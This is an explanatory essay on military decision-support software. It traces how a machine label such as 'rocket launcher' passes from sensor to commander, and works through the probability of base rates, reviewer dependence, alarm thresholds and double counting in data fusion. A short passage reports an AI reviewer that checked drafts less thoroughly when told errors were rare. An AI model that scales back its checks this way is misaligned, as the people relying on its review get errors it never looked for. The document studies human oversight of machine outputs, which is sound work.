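# Machine judgements in military command: how errors travel from sensors to decisions, and what keeps human judgement meaningful

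## How machine judgements enter the chain of command

A military decision-support system is software that gathers data and gives information, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces use such software to plan supplies, follow aircraft and ships, and choose targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, traces these systems back to the 1970s; the early ones relied on decision trees that people had written. Many older systems always give the same answer to the same inputs. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from many examples. They can do tasks for which nobody can write a rule, such as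 telling a tank from a lorry in an aerial photograph, but their outputs are harder for users to predict or explain.

When a thermal camera records that one patch of ground is warmer than the rest, it produces a sensor reading. If software turns that reading into "vehicle, engine recently running, 85 per cent", the output is a machine judgement, which is a claim about what something is, how likely it is or how much it matters. A machine judgement can be wrong even when the sensor works perfectly, and it may pass through several people and programs before it reaches a commander.

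### Command, intelligence and the targeting cycle

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander understands a situation and directs forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) quotes the US Department of Defense's definition, in which a designated commander exercises authority and direction over assigned forces. *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a longer version that includes the equipment, communications, facilities and procedures the commander uses. Software that informs a commander is therefore part of command and control, although it holds no authority.

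Officers often describe command as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the first two, where it turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture. It can also help with the "decide" step by generating and ranking courses of action, the alternative plans a staff puts before a commander.

Targeting is the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, which may overlap. First, the commander issues objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and prioritise targets, and analyse which weapons or other means would work against them. In the fourth phase, the commander decides and planners assign forces. Units then plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results to inform the next round of targeting.

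Intelligence staff work in nearly every phase of targeting. They find and describe possible targets, report on enemy defences, warn when an attack would mean losing a useful source of information, and judge the damage afterwards. Planners, operators and lawyers contribute their own expertise. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls the whole process "inherently estimative", which is true with or without machine learning.

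The time available for targeting varies widely. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff can plan for in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that appear or change during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards in both, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before the attack.

### Six functions of a decision-support system

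Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, list six functions that together define an AI-enabled decision-support system:

- Ingest: the system takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather data and orders, connects them, and keeps a knowledge base up to date.
- Generate: it produces information for a particular user's role, such as a prioritised list of likely threats for an artillery officer.
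- Enable: users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: it carries out steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending a target assignment.
- Share: it passes all or part of the knowledge base to other authorised users, and can filter by classification or bandwidth.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with other information systems and combat systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

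Machine judgements arise mostly in the first two functions. Even connecting two reports to one object is a judgement, since the reports may concern different objects. The remaining functions affect how far those judgements travel and in what form. For example, an officer who leaves the confidence column out of a custom display no longer sees how uncertain each label was.

### One vehicle, from sensor to order

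In a hypothetical case, a drone over a farming district photographs a long vehicle under a net, next to a barn. The vehicle could be a rocket launcher, or a water tanker that a farmer has covered to shade it.

The raw image is a grid of pixels with a time and a position attached. Software on the drone or at a ground station receives it first. The image does not show what is under the net, or what happened before and after it was taken.

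Next, detection software draws a box around some of the pixels and attaches a label and a score, such as "vehicle, 0.94". An imagery analyst receives the box, probably in a queue with boxes from many other images. She may never see images in which the software found nothing, so a vehicle it missed in one of them would not appear in her queue.

A classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories) compares the object's pixels with patterns from its training examples and returns "rocket launcher, 0.81". The analyst sees only this top result, so she does not see that "tanker" came second with 0.16, or that the training images included no farm equipment under nets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can report wrong classifications with high confidence, so the score is a poor guide to which labels need a closer look. The U.S. Air Force also distinguishes what a target is,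 which the senses or sensors can detect, from what it does, which staff usually have to infer. Even a correct label would not show whether the launcher works or whether its crew abandoned it a month ago.

As further sightings arrive, software links them into a track, which represents a single object and its history of positions. A watch officer sees a numbered symbol on a map, perhaps a red diamond for "hostile", with a line behind it. The line may look the same whether a camera followed the vehicle throughout or the software filled a gap. If the launcher drove into a wood and a tanker drove out on the other side, the software may have given the tanker the launcher's number.

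The track then becomes an entry in a database and a symbol on the common operational picture, the map that several headquarters share. Officers who never saw the image now receive it as an entry that may read "rocket launcher, hostile, 14:20", without the score or the runner-up category. Those details belong to its provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what people or programs did to it. Without provenance, staff can easily fall into double counting, or treating several reports from one source as independent confirmation. For example, an intelligence officer writes a report from the database entry, the report enters a second database, and a colleague finds two records that agree because both come from the same photograph.

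Some organisations deliberately label machine output. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products made without human involvement. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the label also shows whether the machine analysed the image or sent out the product. The label helps only readers who receive it with the content, and an officer who copies one line into a briefing slide can leave it out.

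The next step is the target nomination, a proposal to consider a person, object or place for attack. The output is now a sentence or a short file, such as "Rocket launcher beside barn, supports enemy artillery, recommend engagement." Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure, staff open an electronic target folder and move the vehicle through a series of lists. The vehicle starts as a nomination for development and becomes a candidate once its file meets set standards. A validation board then checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement before it joins the list of approved targets. Intelligence agencies can also vet a target by re-examining what it is and does. Vetting is optional, and because the agencies could not vet every target, the Joint Chiefs reserve it for those the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation. If the barn vehicle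 has a confident label, the commander has little reason to request vetting.

Staff then rank the nominations. The barn vehicle becomes number 7 of 60 on a draft priority list, with a cut line that marks how many targets the available forces can probably attack. Planners who receive the list see the order, but not how narrowly the vehicle ranked above number 8 or that it would drop off the list if its label changed to "tanker".

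Legal and collateral checks produce a military lawyer's opinion and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. To make the estimate, a trained officer enters the weapon, the type of target and the civilians nearby into software, which returns a score. In many armed forces, a score above a threshold sends the decision to a higher authority. The calculation assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If a supposed launcher is in fact a tanker, the count of people nearby omits the farmer driving it. Staff also consult the no-strike list of protected places, but it includes only the places somebody has entered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that commanders must not settle such decisions by numbers alone.

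Staff condense the folder into a brief for the commander's approval. She sees a photograph, a rank, a harm estimate and a recommended weapon, and can approve the list, reject it or change it. She can ask how anyone knows that the vehicle is a launcher, but finding the answer may take longer than the schedule allows. Once she approves the list, an artillery unit receives an order with a location, a weapon and a time. The crew who fire have the least information about why the vehicle is on the list.

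Staff also lose information without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides at several headquarters. When new information moves a target to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still schedule the attack. A shared database removes that danger, but it also sends a wrong label to every headquarters at once.

### Who or what receives the output

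The commander in the example makes the decision and has the authority to refuse, wait or send another drone, so she can still stop an error that reaches her.

The analyst and staff officers who pass the output on may correct it, or accidentally change it, for example by rounding "0.81" up to "confirmed". Their names on the file suggest that somebody checked the label, even if they only forwarded it. They are more likely to catch an error if they look at the image and not only at the text.

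Another program may also use the output. Holland Michel, writing for the ICRC, describes a chain in which one system identifies a threat, a second plans a response and a third selects the weapon. An error in the first can pass through all three, with fewer people along the way who could stop it. A planning program will treat the label "rocket launcher" the same way whether the score behind it was 0.81 or 0.99, unless its developers designed it to check the score.

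Connections between programs are already common. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, partners receive detections from its image-analysis software, NGA Maven, for use in their own tools. Whitworth told an audience that by May 2025 the software had 20,000 active users through more than 35 such tools (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025). At the far end of the chain, once a person has approved a fire order, the US Army's Maven Smart System, a separate product, can send it directly to the program that controls artillery. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, make such connections harder to map because their designers cannot list in advance every input an agent will use.

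### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system leaves that step to a person, who is also legally responsible. The ICRC holds that people must make legal determinations, such as whether an object is a lawful target, and cannot transfer them to a program.

The two can nevertheless contain the same software. A classifier that labels the barn vehicle for an analyst could also steer a weapon towards it. Holland Michel argues that the practical difference shrinks as systems grow more complex. When one program merges detection, planning and the choice of weapon into a single proposal, the person can only approve or reject it, so she has to decide whether to trust the system. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) add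 that the international debate has focused on autonomous weapons, although other military uses of AI may have more influence. They also caution that the word "support" implies a benefit that some systems do not deliver.

A considerable difference remains. A person facing a proposal has the opportunity to delay it or demand a second source, but nobody has that opportunity once an autonomous weapon is choosing its own targets. Whether people use the opportunity under time pressure is an empirical question.

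### Trusting an automated aid too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst shows this bias if she normally compares two images but accepts the software's label of "rocket launcher" after glancing at only one, even though the software often fails on that type of image. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which officers cross-check less because they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

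The bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the analyst nominates the farmer's tanker because the aid labelled it "launcher". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, as when she misses a real launcher in plain view in the next image because the aid drew no box around it. A single mistake does not prove bias, because someone who sensibly follows an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes follow wrong advice. To show bias, researchers need to know how often the aid is right and how well people do without it.

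Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. For example, an officer might switch off the alerts after one embarrassing false alarm and go back to a manual search that misses more launchers.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a judgement is right. Suppose a system has labelled 100 vehicles "rocket launcher" with scores of about 0.8. The system is well calibrated if about 80 of them were launchers, and overconfident if only 50 were. The term also applies to people, whose trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. For example, an officer might rely on the system by day but double-check its labels at night, when it fails more often.

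Calibration depends on the base rate, the share of real cases among everything examined. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in a district are launchers, the base rate is 1 per cent. Scores calibrated on test images in which half the vehicles were launchers will generally be far too high in that district.

### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on these errors is theoretical. Probability theory shows exactly how errors combine if the assumptions hold, but it cannot establish whether two officers in a real headquarters check a label independently or merely read the same screen.

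In laboratory experiments, researchers plant errors in a decision aid's advice and count how many participants catch them. Because the researchers know the right answers and can change one condition at a time, they can identify causes. The participants often have little training in the task and nothing at stake, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a command post. Experiments with soldiers and officers test people with more relevant expertise, but many use short written scenarios, and an officer's answer on a questionnaire may differ from what the same officer would do on duty at three in the morning.

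Researchers can run an AI model through the same command scenario hundreds of times, which is not possible in a staff exercise. The results apply only to that model with those instructions, and a newer model may behave differently.

Systems in use provide the most relevant evidence, but that evidence is also the least complete. Officials tend to publish figures on speed and numbers of users, but seldom publish error rates. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is hard to establish what part a system played in a particular use of force. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy forces them to make educated guesses about some systems.

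Official inquiries can use logs and testimony to reconstruct a single event, sometimes minute by minute, and show how a wrong label moved through an actual chain of command. They usually begin after something has gone badly wrong. Nobody has a reason to open an inquiry when an analyst looks again and deletes a wrong label, so inquiries cannot show how often people catch such errors.

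## How error rates change as a judgement passes through successive checks

A label such as "rocket launcher" may pass through a classifier, an analyst and several staff officers before a commander acts on it. Any of them can stop a wrong label. If we know the success rate of each check, we can use probability theory to calculate how many wrong labels will remain.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

In an invented example, a drone photographs 10,000 objects in a district, of which 200 (2 per cent) are valid targets. A classifier correctly flags 180 of the valid targets (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 objects (5 per cent). An analyst therefore receives 670 flags, of which 27 per cent are correct.

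The share is low because valid targets are rare. The district has 49 other objects for every valid target, so an error rate of only 5 per cent among them produces more flags than the targets do. Bayes' rule gives the calculation in general form, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(target | flag) = P(flag | target) × P(target) ÷ P(flag)

P(flag), the share of all objects that the classifier flags, is 0.067. The rule gives 0.90 × 0.02 ÷ 0.067 = 0.27, so 27 per cent of flags are right. With the same classifier, 82 per cent of flags would be right in a district where a fifth of the objects were valid targets, but only 3 per cent where 1 object in 500 was. Officers who move the software from the front line to a quiet rear area should therefore trust its flags much less.

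*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, uses this arithmetic to explain why operators may ignore or switch off equipment that did well in tests. Its imaginary cargo scanner has the same rates of 90 and 5 per cent, but only 1 item in 100 contains a threat, so 15 per cent of its alarms are true. Developers look at how many threats the scanner detects, while operators notice how many alarms are false. Testers can save money by using a sample in which half the items are threats, as long as they recalculate for the base rate they expect in the field. In such a sample, about 95 per cent of the district classifier's flags would be right, compared with 27 per cent in the district.

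### Adding a reviewer

Suppose an analyst now reviews all 670 flags. She passes 95 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones. A hurried analyst also passes 95 per cent of the correct flags but rejects only 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Valid targets | Other objects | Share that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| After the classifier | 180 | 490 | 27% |
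| After a careful analyst | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| After a hurried analyst instead | 171 | 392 | 30% |

Odds make the effect of each check easier to see:

odds after a check = odds before × (share of valid targets passed ÷ share of other objects passed)

The odds in the district start at 1 to 49. The classifier multiplies them by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05). The careful analyst then multiplies them by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20), but the hurried analyst by only 1.19. An officer who forwards everything multiplies them by 1, so his signature does not make the list more reliable.

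Every check also loses some valid targets. The classifier misses 20 and the careful analyst rejects another 9, which leaves 171 of the original 200. She cannot recover the 20 because she never sees them. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes the same problem in legal drafts written by AI. A reader can check the citations on the page but has to redo the research to find a missing one.

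Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, analyse this trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. A project needs approval from every level in a hierarchy, but only one approval in a polyarchy. If two careful analysts judged independently and both had to approve, the list would keep about 162 valid targets and 20 other objects. If either could approve alone, it would keep nearly all 180 valid targets that the classifier found, but also 176 other objects. An army that wants to avoid wrong attacks has good reason to require both approvals. For a warning of incoming missiles, where missing a real attack may be fatal, one observer's judgement may be enough to send people to shelter.

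### The check on the machine's mistakes

A wrong machine judgement gets through a review only if two things happen:

P(error survives) = P(machine errs) × P(person misses it | machine erred)

In the district, the classifier wrongly flags 490 of the 10,000 objects and the careful analyst misses a fifth of those errors, so 98 remain. The second factor in the formula, the share of errors the reviewer misses, depends only on cases where the machine is wrong, so a reviewer's overall accuracy can reveal almost nothing about it.

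For example, suppose that 950 of 1,000 machine labels are right. An analyst who accepts every label is 95 per cent accurate but catches no errors. A colleague rejects 30 of the 50 wrong labels, but also 38 of the right ones. Her accuracy is slightly lower, at 94.2 per cent, but she accepts only 20 wrong labels instead of 50. Williams therefore treats the share of incorrect outputs that people catch as the most critical measure of review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

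The difference also appears in real data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge items such as factual claims and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items. The figure was 61.7 per cent with one form of AI assistance and 64.5 per cent with another, so the assistance seemed to make little difference overall. But on the items that the AI model had got wrong, accuracy was about 36 per cent without assistance and 21 or 22 per cent with it. The comparison was observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the lower accuracy, and the participants were online workers rather than intelligence staff.

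Reviewers may also check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this with an AI reviewer that looks for wrong figures in drafts. The reviewer was told that looking up a line took 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste 10 hours. Nine lookups, or 27 minutes, were enough to find any planted error, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained one (27 ÷ 600). The reviewer checked more when it was told that errors were more common. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so errors survived only when it had not looked up such a line.

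Better software may reduce errors less than its developers expect, or even increase them, if analysts check its output less carefully as it improves. Suppose a classifier's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but analysts then miss half of its errors instead of a fifth. The share of all classifications that are wrong and go undetected rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

### Independent and dependent reviewers

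The careful analyst fails to remove 98 wrong flags. A second, equally skilled analyst would leave about 20 of them if her mistakes were independent of the first analyst's. But if both look at the same photograph with the label "rocket launcher" already on the screen, and one mistakes a tanker for a launcher because of its outline under the net, the other will probably do the same, even if they never speak. In the worst case, the second analyst passes all 98.

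Nuclear safety engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that several people will make mistakes in a row. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park set out to revise it in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In THERP's formulas, N is the chance that the second person would make the error independently, here 0.20.

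| Dependence | Chance that the second analyst also misses the error | Wrong flags left out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N = 0.20 | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 = 0.24 | 24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 = 0.31 | 31 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 = 0.60 | 59 |
| Complete | 1 | 98 |

The choice of level is itself a judgement, but the table shows how misleading it can be to multiply the error rates of successive reviewers as if they were independent. Taking a second photograph from another angle may reduce errors more than having a second reviewer approve the first photograph.

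A second program may also repeat the first one's errors, since its developers may have used similar training images. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means both sources fail on the same items. The figure was 0.60 for two AI models and 0.41 for a person and a model. On those tasks, an unaided person was therefore a more useful check on a model than another model was, though still far from independent.

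### Where to set the alarm threshold

The classifier's developers can choose how readily it flags objects. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes that choice. Each object produces evidence, such as a score, and the classifier flags the object if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Valid targets tend to produce more evidence than other objects, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations, is the classifier's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime").

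The district classifier has a d′ of about 2.9. At that sensitivity, a looser threshold that caught 99 per cent of the valid targets would add 18 correct flags, but wrong flags would rise from 490 to about 2,700. A stricter threshold that caught only 80 per cent would cut wrong flags to about 180.

For a machine that acts alone, the best threshold depends on the base rate and the cost of each kind of error. If correct decisions cost nothing, the machine should raise an alarm when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a valid target as from another object:

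(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 2 per cent, the result is 49 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 1 if a miss is 49 times as harmful. The formula does not account for the person who has to check the alarms.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator who, once alerted, examines the data and confirms or rejects the machine's decision. The operator and the machine receive partly correlated information, and the machine's alarm threshold affects how many alarms the operator has to examine. Sorkin and Woods found that the threshold that works best for the machine alone does not work best for the pair, and they recommended adjusting it to the operator's workload.

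In the district example, if the analysts have just enough time to review 670 flags carefully, the looser threshold leaves them less than a quarter as much time for each flag. If they then work like the hurried analyst, they pass 188 valid targets and about 2,150 other objects, so only 8 per cent of the final list is right. With the strict threshold and careful review, the list contains 152 valid targets and about 36 other objects, so 81 per cent of it is right. A commander might still accept more false flags to avoid missing a target, but only if the staff have time to remove them.

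More staff time can also favour a looser threshold. In *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments*, Veit, Wilber and colleagues (2015) had software find cars in photographs and asked people to remove the false detections. When people had more time, the best results came from a threshold that made the software less accurate on its own.

Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms. They cite Sorkin and Woods's finding that an operator and a machine may outperform the operator alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, however, student pilots steered more accurately and judged conflicts with other aircraft better when the alerting system gave four false alarms for every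 miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. More than half of the aircraft in these trials were real conflicts, and about 72 per cent of the simple on-off alarms were correct even at the low threshold. The results therefore do not justify a similarly low threshold where valid targets are rare.

False alarms may also change how people work. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups sorting computer security alarms, of which 50 per cent were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The group with more false alarms worked 40 per cent more slowly, and the share of their accepted alarms that were real was 47 per cent lower (both figures compare medians). The second difference does not show that they judged worse, because the careful analyst in the district example would show the same fall if false alarms rose from 50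 to 86 per cent, even with her success rates unchanged. The experiment found no significant difference in sensitivity between the groups.

### How much a person can add

In the district, the analyst sees only what the classifier has flagged. In another common arrangement, a person examines everything and the machine adds a simple alert. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best result such a pair can achieve if the person and the machine use independent information:

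joint d′ ≈ √(d′person² + d′machine² − 0.3 × d′person × d′machine)

If the machine and the person each have a sensitivity of 1, their combined sensitivity is about 1.3. If the machine has 2 and the person 1, the detailed calculation gives about 2.06, barely better than the machine alone. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 could reach 1.41 if they shared their full evidence rather than a yes-or-no alert, which is one reason to pass on scores as well as labels. These figures are upper limits. If the person gives the alert too much or too little weight, the pair can do worse than its better member alone.

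*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies similar reasoning to an operator who decides whether a weapon system attacks. It defines the human share of responsibility as H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z), where Y is the machine's label, Z is whether an attack happens, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share is 0 if the label always determines the outcome and 1 if the operator's decisions are unrelated to the label.

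They assume a rational operator who has separate information and knows how good the machine is. Once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20 per cent, even though the operator formally makes every decision. The human share rises if the operator and the designers weigh the possible errors very differently. For example, an operator who considers a wrong attack far worse than the designers did will follow the machine less often.

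Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" does not alone give that person much influence. But their measure does not show whether the influence is good. For example, an operator who approved or refused attacks by tossing a coin would receive a share of 1.

### The arithmetic of review time

If 20 people working a 12-hour shift receive 1,000 target nominations, they have an average of 14.4 person-minutes for each. Reviewing every nomination twice would leave 7.2 minutes per review, and less after meals, handovers and briefings. They would also have less time per nomination during busy periods, such as an hour in which 300 arrive.

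If a proper review takes half an hour, the team can review 480 nominations and leave 520 for the next shift. A commander can add staff or let those 520 wait. If she demands all 1,000 by the end of the shift, careful analysts will have to rush like the hurried one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore treats review as effective only if people have more time to decide than a competent reviewer needs.

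Staff can also choose which items to check first. In the car experiment, Veit and colleagues compared checking detections in random order with checking those with the lowest confidence scores first. People reached the same accuracy in 62.9 per cent less time with the second method. This method works only if low scores indicate likely errors, and a mistake with a high score could stay unchecked at the end of the queue.

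Approving more target nominations leads to more wrong approvals, even if the error rate stays the same. If 1 per cent of approved nominations are wrong, 100 approvals contain one wrong target on average and 10,000 contain 100. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that even a low margin of error could put thousands of civilians at risk when systems propose targets at an unprecedented rate. The number of people in danger also depends on how many are near each wrong target, which the error rate does not measure.

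### Conditions and limits

A further check makes a target list more reliable if the reviewer approves valid targets at a higher rate than other objects among the cases that reach her. Her success rate on ordinary cases may not apply to these cases, because earlier checks have removed the easier mistakes. The chain reduces harm if its reviewers have the time and information to find the remaining errors, and if the valid targets they wrongly reject matter less than the wrong attacks they prevent.

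These models also simplify the world. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that in the standard theory every object is either signal or noise. A tanker that supplies both a farm and an army unit does not fit easily into either category. The district example follows one flag at a time, whereas staff often merge several reports about the same object. Its reviewers can only pass or reject a flag, while a real analyst may ask for another photograph.

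Finally, the calculations start from error rates that staff may not know. Cazares notes that when a system searches a continuous stretch of road for bombs, testers have no natural way to count the places where it correctly gave no alarm, so they have to report false alarms per kilometre or per hour instead. During operations, nobody has a list of the 200 valid targets to check the classifier against. Staff can estimate the base rate from past records or intelligence, but some of those records may contain unverified machine judgements.

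## What is lost when machine judgements are merged and passed on

Software and staff at headquarters usually merge reports about an object from several sensors and offices into a single entry, then pass it on. The theory of data fusion shows how much confidence a merged entry deserves, but applying it requires knowing which reports share a source, and in a large network often nobody knows this.

### Counting one report several times

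Suppose one in five covered vehicles in a district is a rocket launcher, so the odds are 1 to 4 before any report arrives. A report of "launcher" is four times as likely when the vehicle is a launcher as when it isn't. Each independent report of "launcher" therefore multiplies the odds by 4.

| Reports of "launcher" | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if all repeat one sensor reading |
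|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 50% |
| Three | 94% | 50% |

An officer who mistakes three copies of one report for three independent reports will put the probability that a vehicle is a launcher at 94 per cent, when it should be 50. Among 100 such vehicles, she would expect about 6 to be something other than launchers, but about 50 would be.

This mistake is easy to make in a network. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, write that the volume of exchanged data soon makes it impossible to track which sensor supplied what. They describe three ways the errors of two tracking stations become linked. The stations may have used the same information, or their sensors may interfere with each other. Even stations that never communicate can make linked errors when they predict where the same vehicle will go, because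 an unexpected turn throws off both predictions.

Two headquarters can also count a single report several times by sending it back and forth. Suppose both start at odds of 1 to 4. Headquarters A has one photograph, which multiplies its odds by 4 and brings them to even. A sends that multiplier to B, which has no evidence of its own and also moves to even odds. B sends the multiplier back, A treats it as new evidence, and A's odds rise to 4 to 1. A's next message carries its combined multiplier of 16, which takes B to 16 to 1, and B's reply carries a multiplier of 64, which takes A to 256 to 1. After four messages, A is 99.6 per cent sure from one photograph. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) uses the term "rumor propagation" for the overconfident and wrong beliefs that spread through a network when its software does not account for shared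 information.

The inflated figure is also hard to correct. Suppose a genuinely new photograph is four times as likely to come from a tanker as from a launcher. The correct probability of a launcher falls from 50 to 20 per cent, but A's figure falls only to 98 per cent. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) describes the same problem in estimates of position, where one overconfident input dominates the merged result and hinders later correction.

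Forsling and colleagues simulated double counting with a car and a truck that both track a van near a road junction and exchange their estimates. When the car's software merged the estimates as if they were independent, it tracked the van fairly well at first. As double counting built up, the software gave new measurements too little weight, and its estimate overshot the van's turn. This was one simulated run, though they describe the result as typical.

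Software can avoid double counting entirely by subtracting the information two estimates share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* explains that this is straightforward when the network is a simple tree or when every station is linked to every other. In other networks, the software generally has to track the history of every piece of information that a station has ever sent or received.

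Sometimes even that is not enough. In an example from *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), a station receives an early estimate directly and again inside two later ones. Because it has the original, it can subtract the extra copies. Without the direct link, it could not remove them exactly. An intelligence officer has a similar problem if she receives two assessments that both rely on a photograph she has never seen.

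### Assuming the worst about shared sources

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a more cautious method, covariance intersection, in 1997. It merges estimates safely when nobody knows how far their errors are linked. Let V be the variance of an estimate, meaning its average squared error. For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, the ordinary rule for two independent estimates is:

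1 ÷ V = 1 ÷ V₁ + 1 ÷ V₂

Covariance intersection adds a weight w, between 0 and 1:

1 ÷ V = w ÷ V₁ + (1 − w) ÷ V₂

The software chooses the w that gives the smallest error. Since the two weights add up to 1, information that both estimates contain counts only once.

If two stations each locate a vehicle with a typical error of 10 metres, the ordinary rule gives a merged error of 7.1 metres. This figure is too low unless the stations' errors are independent. Covariance intersection, a merging method that does not assume independence, leaves the figure at 10 metres. Forsling and colleagues prove that its stated error never falls below the true average error, however strongly the inputs are linked.

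The drawback of covariance intersection is that it gives up real gains in accuracy when the inputs are independent. With a single quantity, it keeps the better of the two estimates. It helps more when the estimates have different weaknesses. For example, if one station is accurate to 10 metres from east to west but only to 100 metres from north to south, and the other is the reverse, covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 metres in each direction. The ordinary rule gives just under 10 metres for independent inputs. Noack, Sijs and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, consider the method often too cautious because the extreme correlations it allows for rarely occur in practice.

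A similar weighting can be used for labels. In the launcher example, it would multiply the odds by 4ʷ × 4¹⁻ʷ, which is always 4. Two reports would give a probability of 50 per cent, even if they were independent and the correct probability was 80 per cent. A commander who fears a wrong attack may prefer this underestimate, but one waiting for warning of a missile may not.

The guarantee also requires that no input understate its own error, which matters a great deal for machine learning. If a classifier gives a farmer's tanker a score of 0.99 for "launcher", covariance intersection offers no protection.

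### When merging corrects errors

Fusion can help because sensors have different weaknesses, so one can correct another. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of satellite navigation, which measures a vehicle's position but not its orientation. Software can infer the orientation by combining the measurements with a model of how vehicles move.

Fusion can correct a wrong label in the same way. Suppose a photograph has raised the probability of a launcher to 50 per cent. A radar that penetrates the net then returns a shape that is eight times as likely to come from a tanker as from a launcher. The odds of a launcher fall from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of about 11 per cent. Two more photographs from the same angle might not have exposed the mistake.

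Merging can still help when errors are linked, as long as staff know how strong the link is. For the two stations with errors of 10 metres, if the correlation between their errors is 0.6, where 1 means they always err together, the best merged estimate has an error of 8.9 metres. This is a smaller gain than with independent stations.

Forsling and colleagues note that a single centre that receives all the data can, in principle, merge it optimally. But the whole network then depends on that centre. A decentralised network keeps working if one station fails, and operators can add or remove stations during use. Armed forces that expect attacks on their headquarters therefore have reason to want a decentralised network, even though it makes shared sources harder to trace.

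Merging also depends on matching reports to the right object. A matching rule that is too loose can attach a launcher's history to a tanker, while one that is too strict can show one aircraft as two on the screen. Operators who know there is only one aircraft then lose confidence in the picture, and a crew may fire two salvos at one target.

Fusion therefore works best when the sensors fail for different reasons and give accurate error estimates, and when the network records which reports share a source and matches each report to the right object. A second classifier trained on similar images fails for the same reasons as the first.

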